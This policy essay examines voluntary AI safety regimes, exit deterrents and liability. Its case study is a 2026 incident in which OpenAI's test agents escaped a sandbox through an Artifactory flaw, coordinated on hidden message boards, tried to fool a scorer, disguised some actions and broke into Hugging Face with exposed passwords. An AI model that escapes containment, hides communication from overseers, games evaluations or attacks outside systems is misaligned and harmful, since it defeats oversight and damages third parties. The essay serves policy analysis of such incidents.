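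Some organizations can be useful without binding their members. *The strength of weakness* (Green, 2015) describes climate "pseudo-clubs" that are easy to join, offer small benefits and impose few sanctions. They can still do useful technical work, such as finding better ways to measure greenhouse gases. The NIST consortium and the Open Secure AI Alliance could be valuable in the same way, even if neither can stop a member from releasing a dangerous model.

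### Making it costly to leave

A company can lose by leaving a club even when the rules allow it to leave. It may have bought equipment or trained staff to meet the club's standards, and its customers may be angry if it goes. A regime's designers can add other deterrents.

| Device | What a departing member loses | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | The advantage of surprise | The NIST consortium, probably, since research agreements of its kind often require 30 days |
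| Bond | A deposit | No AI body is known to; the Forum's funding commitment is a weak substitute |
| Insurance | Affordable cover | Nuclear operators |
| Customer or cloud contract | Sales or computing power | No AI body is known to; some foreign buyers favour suppliers with ISO 14001 |
| Legal recognition | The right to trade, or easier dealings with a regulator | FINRA and, more weakly, the EU Code |

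**Notice periods** put little burden on an honest company, and in the simple game they remove the gain from leaving. They work if the other members can respond before the notice runs out. Thirty days might be enough to reassign researchers, but probably not to plan and start a large training run. A departing lab could also use the time to prepare in secret, so an evaluator would have to keep its access to the lab until the last day.

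OpenAI's nonprofit already has to notify two attorneys general before it agrees to certain changes in the company's structure, whereas California lets a lab announce a change to its safety framework after making it.

Bonds would deter a lab from ignoring the notice period. If skipping a test would earn a lab $100 million and the lab had a one in four chance of being caught, the forfeited bond would have to be at least $400 million to remove the expected profit. The Forum's fees are a tiny fraction of that.

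An independent party would have to hold the bond and decide whether a member had breached its obligations. Forfeited money shouldn't go to the other members, because they would then profit from accusing a competitor. The holder should keep a departing lab's bond until the notice period has ended and an auditor has checked the lab's conduct as a member. Otherwise a lab could cheat, resign and collect its money the same day. A lab that had complied would get everything back, so it could leave without penalty.

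A bond wouldn't make an illegal agreement lawful. If competition law forbids labs from agreeing to slow down, a court is unlikely to help anyone collect a deposit that secured the agreement.

OpenAI's old threat to the vested equity of departing staff worked somewhat like a bond, though it protected the company and not the public.

Insurance gives nuclear operators a reason to stay in INPO, as does the knowledge that an accident at one plant could hurt them all. Insurance would be harder to use this way with AI labs, because insurers have few past accidents from which to estimate the risk, and a very rich lab could choose to go without cover. A law or large customers would probably have to make insurance compulsory first.

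Customers and cloud providers could put a safety promise into an ordinary commercial contract. A bank might require its AI supplier to remain in a recognised body and pass an annual audit, with a right to cancel if it didn't. The supplier would then risk losing the contract if it left the body, and it couldn't remove that term alone. Potoski and Prakash give some reason to think this can work, since demand from overseas customers encourages companies in developing countries to join ISO 14001.

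A cloud provider could make a similar rule for access to its chips. This would affect a lab sooner than a customer's contract would, because the lab could lose computing power while still training a model. But it would do little to restrain Google, which runs its own data centres. Several cloud providers also compete with the labs or invest in them. If the providers agreed among themselves to cut off a lab, they might break competition law.

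**Legal recognition** can be the most powerful device, as it is for FINRA. Regulators can also reward members informally. The US Environmental Protection Agency promised no special treatment to companies that joined its 33/50 programme to reduce toxic releases, but a study that Potoski and Prakash cite found that inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for others.

Larger rewards don't always attract more members. Nash found that the government programmes offering the most regulatory relief tended to have the fewest members. One likely reason is that agencies demand more in return for more relief. If a government offered labs legal protection for joining a strict safety body, few might therefore join unless it made membership compulsory.

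All these devices give power to whoever writes the rules. Once members stand to lose a lot by leaving, the body can tighten its standards and expect them to accept this, and companies that foresee this may never join. ISO reduces the danger by requiring any change to a standard to be approved by two-thirds of the members that helped to develop it and three-quarters of all those voting.

A start-up that posted a bond with the planned Standards Authority would need similar protection from the three founders. The Authority could let a member leave and take back its bond whenever the others changed the rules without its consent. This would also be fair, since a company that agreed to one set of rules has not promised to obey any rules its competitors write later.

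## Who answers when a member causes harm

Bonds and notice periods mostly protect members from one another. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum and had no part in the test. OpenAI had joined or signed most of the regimes that existed at the time, so the attack is a good case for examining what those regimes offered an outsider.

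### Warnings from May to July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn flaws in software into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own machines.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had been misusing Artifactory for months. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and added their own, creating a message board OpenAI had never intended. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and a team inside OpenAI noticed some of this around the same time.

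OpenAI then missed two clearer chances to stop. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory, responders found signs of an intruder with administrator access. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the password the agents shared and told JFrog about the flaw. But OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

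### The attack

On 8 July, agents built a new message board by hiding messages in the names of folders. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked from records that OpenAI gave them.

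Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw they had to exploit could not give them access. Within hours they worked out how to produce the secret code that would prove success. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had apparently never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

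An agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face passwords on 10 July and shared them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's data-processing system and downloaded four private collections of code. They got from one of these parts to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face later said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to cybersecurity tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

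### How Hugging Face found out who did it

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help from OpenAI. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had told law enforcement about the attack but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July another alert went off at OpenAI, this time because agents were attacking the company's own systems. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the passwords after the break-in. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

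Hugging Face therefore didn't learn who had attacked it until a week after the attack ended, and then partly by luck, since the alert concerned a different set of actions. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Outsiders can't easily check this, but it suggests OpenAI could have prevented the attack with methods it already understood.

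The main reports and inquiries followed over the next four months:

- **24 July:** OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, while executives at other AI companies pressed it for details (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026)).
- **3 August:** Iowa's attorney general announced that a coalition of 15 states was demanding transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)).
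- **10 August:** A committee of the California Assembly held a hearing on the attack.
- **24 August:** Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General (2026)).
- **26 August:** OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood published theirs.
- **Early September:** California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation.
- **10 September:** Senator Josh Hawley's investigation became public (Solender and Curi (2026), in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). Senators from both parties had sent OpenAI separate questions, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).
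- **16 November:** Bonta sued OpenAI.

### Which duties applied

The table covers the regimes that applied to OpenAI in July. The White House accord and the Paris declaration came later, and the Open Secure AI Alliance started two weeks after the attack.

| Regime | OpenAI's position | Duty to prevent, warn or report | Could Hugging Face invoke it? | What is known, and what is not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
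| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Author | To test models and have adequate safeguards | No | OpenAI said it would review the incident under the framework |
| Agreement with California | Party | To have a board committee oversee safety | No, it is a deal with the state | The committee oversaw OpenAI's review; the state later sued on other grounds |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member | No published duty; members share warnings voluntarily | No, Hugging Face is not a member | Not public: the terms of the sharing agreement |
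| NIST consortium | Member | No published duty to test models or report incidents | No | NIST described plans for activity to resume in August |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Signatory | To test models and work towards sharing information about risks, if the pledge had not lapsed | No | The agents escaped during a test of this kind |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Signatory | To hold back a model whose risks stayed above OpenAI's thresholds | No | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July |
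| EU AI Act and Code | Covered by the Act; signatory of the Code | To report serious incidents, perhaps within five days | No, reports go to the AI Office | The EU's technology commissioner says OpenAI filed incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | Covered | To follow its own framework and report critical incidents | No, the attorney general enforces it | A state official said the attack fell below the reporting threshold |
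| Computer crime law, contract and civil claims | Covered, and a customer of Hugging Face | Not to break into other people's systems | Yes, by complaining to the police or suing | Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement |

Hugging Face could invoke only the last row, which would have applied even if OpenAI had never joined anything. OpenAI's status as a customer may matter more to Hugging Face than its membership of the Forum. An online platform's terms of service usually forbid customers to break into it, so Hugging Face might have a claim for breach of contract. California's Unfair Competition Law requires a private party to show lost money or property, and Hugging Face might also meet that requirement because it had to rebuild machines and hire forensic specialists.

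Criminal law is a poor fit because most hacking offences require a guilty state of mind. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said people would probably call the same intrusion cyber-espionage if a foreign state had ordered it.

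SB 53 did not require a report of the incident, though it looks like the law best suited to it. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured. The agents had tried to deceive OpenAI's scorer, but the law's provision on deceptive models excludes behaviour during an evaluation. This exception makes sense for a test in which researchers invite a model to lie and no one outside is affected, but much less sense once the model has left the test and is attacking another company.

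State Senator Scott Wiener thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. An auditor might not have noticed a message board that OpenAI's own incident leaders missed, but a yearly audit would at least have given somebody outside the company a reason to look at its test environment.

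The European duty is harder to judge. If the Code's five-day limit applied and ran from 20 July, OpenAI's first report would have been due on 25 July. But the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and it is debatable whether the Act covers such a model. The Commission also had no power to enforce these duties until 2 August.

### When several labs share a contractor

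OpenAI ran the ExploitGym test itself. Labs also pay outside companies to run tests, and some of these companies work for several competitors. One of them, Irregular, was involved in test incidents at Meta and Google. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has said other incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

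Suppose a contractor builds an isolated test environment, a lab supplies a model with its safeguards off, and the model gets out and attacks a hospital. The lab could say the contractor promised a secure environment, and the contractor could reply that the lab did not explain how capable the model was. Both might be right, and their contract will probably settle how they share the cost.

But the hospital never signed that contract and shouldn't have to find out which of them made the mistake. It would be fairer for the lab to answer to the hospital first and recover what it can from the contractor afterwards. The lab decides whether to run the test and whether to use a contractor, benefits from the result, and usually has more money. A contractor that hid a known flaw would be an exception and should answer to the hospital directly.

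In public, the parties to the Hugging Face attack divided responsibility roughly as follows. OpenAI said that its models had carried out the attack, though the agents had depended on other people's mistakes. JFrog, whose program had previously unknown flaws, worked with OpenAI to test fixes. Hugging Face repaired two weaknesses in its system. The agents had also taken over an application on Modal, a cloud service, but Modal said its "platform and isolation were not compromised" because the application belonged to a customer. This does not settle who should pay, but OpenAI did not make Hugging Face seek redress from OpenAI's suppliers.

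A shared contractor also creates a risk that a lab's own test team does not. A flaw in the contractor's environment may affect every lab that uses it, and the contractor may be the first to know. It could repair the flaw for all its clients at once. But if a confidentiality clause stops it from telling one client about another's incident, a second lab may run the same dangerous test a week later. The Forum's channel connects labs with one another, so a contractor would have to rely on the affected lab to pass on the warning. A better contract would let the contractor warn its other clients immediately without naming the lab involved.

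### Does membership make conduct more visible?

Supporters of these regimes argue that membership makes companies easier to watch. OpenAI's conduct after the attack is some good evidence for this. It let the METR and Redwood researchers read more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data, and published a long account of its own failures. The public would otherwise not know that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated.

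However, none of this happened because a body required it. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, and OpenAI decided what outsiders could study. The researchers could not investigate the earlier incidents in May or how OpenAI had responded, which matter most for judging the company. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. The researchers said the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

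They also wrote that their worry about discouraging other labs from inviting investigators affected some of their editing decisions, though they stood by their findings. Their frankness is admirable, but it shows how an evaluator that depends on an invitation may soften a report without being asked.

According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but it told the attorney general's office about more than 80. State investigators thus obtained a figure that voluntary access had not produced. If both figures are right, the public had heard about roughly a third of the incidents. Most were presumably much less serious than the Hugging Face attack, and they were not necessarily all successful attacks.

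METR could explain why the agents acted as they did, which a subpoena would probably not have revealed. The attorney general could ask how often such things happened, but METR had no right to demand that information. METR wants more than it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers and wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst ones, with the ability to run the models and analyse their training data.

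A reader who commented on a copy of the METR and Redwood report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The reader thought legislators should consider compelling companies to accept this after a serious enough incident. Investigators would then no longer depend on companies to invite them in. They would also need to understand frontier models, and few governments employ many people who do.

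### Does it spread responsibility until nobody holds it?

When a company answers to an association, several governments, a board committee and an outside evaluator, each may assume another is dealing with a problem. Something similar happened within OpenAI. One team saw agents using the message board in May, other staff let a suspicious run continue in June, and the leaders responsible for incidents still did not understand the messages' significance in early July. Each group had part of the information, and nobody stopped the tests permanently.

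This was a failure of management, and a company that belonged to no outside body could have made the same mistake. OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out over an industry-wide problem is better evidence that belonging to an industry can blur responsibility. Other labs have had similar incidents, but in one respect this makes OpenAI's position worse, because a company that knows about a common danger has more reason to prepare for it.

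OpenAI admits that its agents carried out the attack, and Bonta has sued its nonprofit and its business. He blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Membership of the Forum excuses neither defendant. The voluntary regimes added very little to what the law already required, and they might still do harm if officials assumed that the industry was handling such incidents itself.

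OpenAI has since tried to make individual duties clearer. If its security and research staff receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the work. California alleges that an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, and that OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for another two hours before a human intervened. If the allegation is true, the new rule either did not cover the run or did not work.

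### Does it give weak performers a good name?

King and Lenox found that chemical companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. A similar suspicion about AI is reasonable. OpenAI belonged to the Forum and scored highest in Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 commitments, yet it restarted its cyber tests two days after finding that someone had taken control of part of its research system.

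According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute's most recent safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain dangers. All four companies, or their parent companies, belong to the Forum. A customer would be wrong to take membership as a sign that these companies would stop at a dangerous point.

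The comparison with chemicals has a serious weakness because nobody knows how often labs outside the Forum have incidents. When KQED reported on the issue in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed escapes from test environments. Labs such as xAI and Mistral might have had none or might not have disclosed them, so a lab that reports its failures can look worse than one that hides them.

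Membership also did little to protect OpenAI's reputation once the facts were public. Within two weeks of its disclosure, 15 states were accusing it of a complete lack of oversight. The reputation a company gains from membership probably matters more before an incident, when a government is deciding whether to inspect the company. Officials can learn from a list of memberships that a lab has certain procedures, but the attack shows how badly those procedures can work.

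### Does it let incumbents decide who may compete?

This worry usually concerns rules of entry, such as those of the planned Standards Authority. The attack revealed a less obvious form of the same power. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the break-in with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines.

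OpenAI has a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models' cyber abilities. It admitted Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents had attacked the company. OpenAI therefore decided when Hugging Face, which also distributes open models that compete with OpenAI's, could use some of its best tools for investigating attacks. A group of labs that agreed on a common list of trusted defenders would have even more power over such companies.

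Labs have a good reason to restrict access, since the commands that help a defender understand an attack could help someone else repeat it. Hugging Face itself said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards. There is no evidence that any lab meant to disadvantage the company, and it managed well with an open model. But its use of an open model is a reason to be careful about rules that would keep such models off the market. If the labs that sell closed models wrote those rules, the next victim might have to ask one of them for permission to investigate.

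The attack has also changed what OpenAI asks of legislators. Mission Local reports that the company's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since the summer called for SB 53 to be stronger. Critics who suspect large labs of using regulation to keep out competitors have a weak case here, because SB 53's heaviest duties don't apply to small developers, and a wider duty to report escapes would have applied to OpenAI first. Their case would be stronger if OpenAI asked for a law requiring every developer to have a licence, or for a private body to decide who deserved one.
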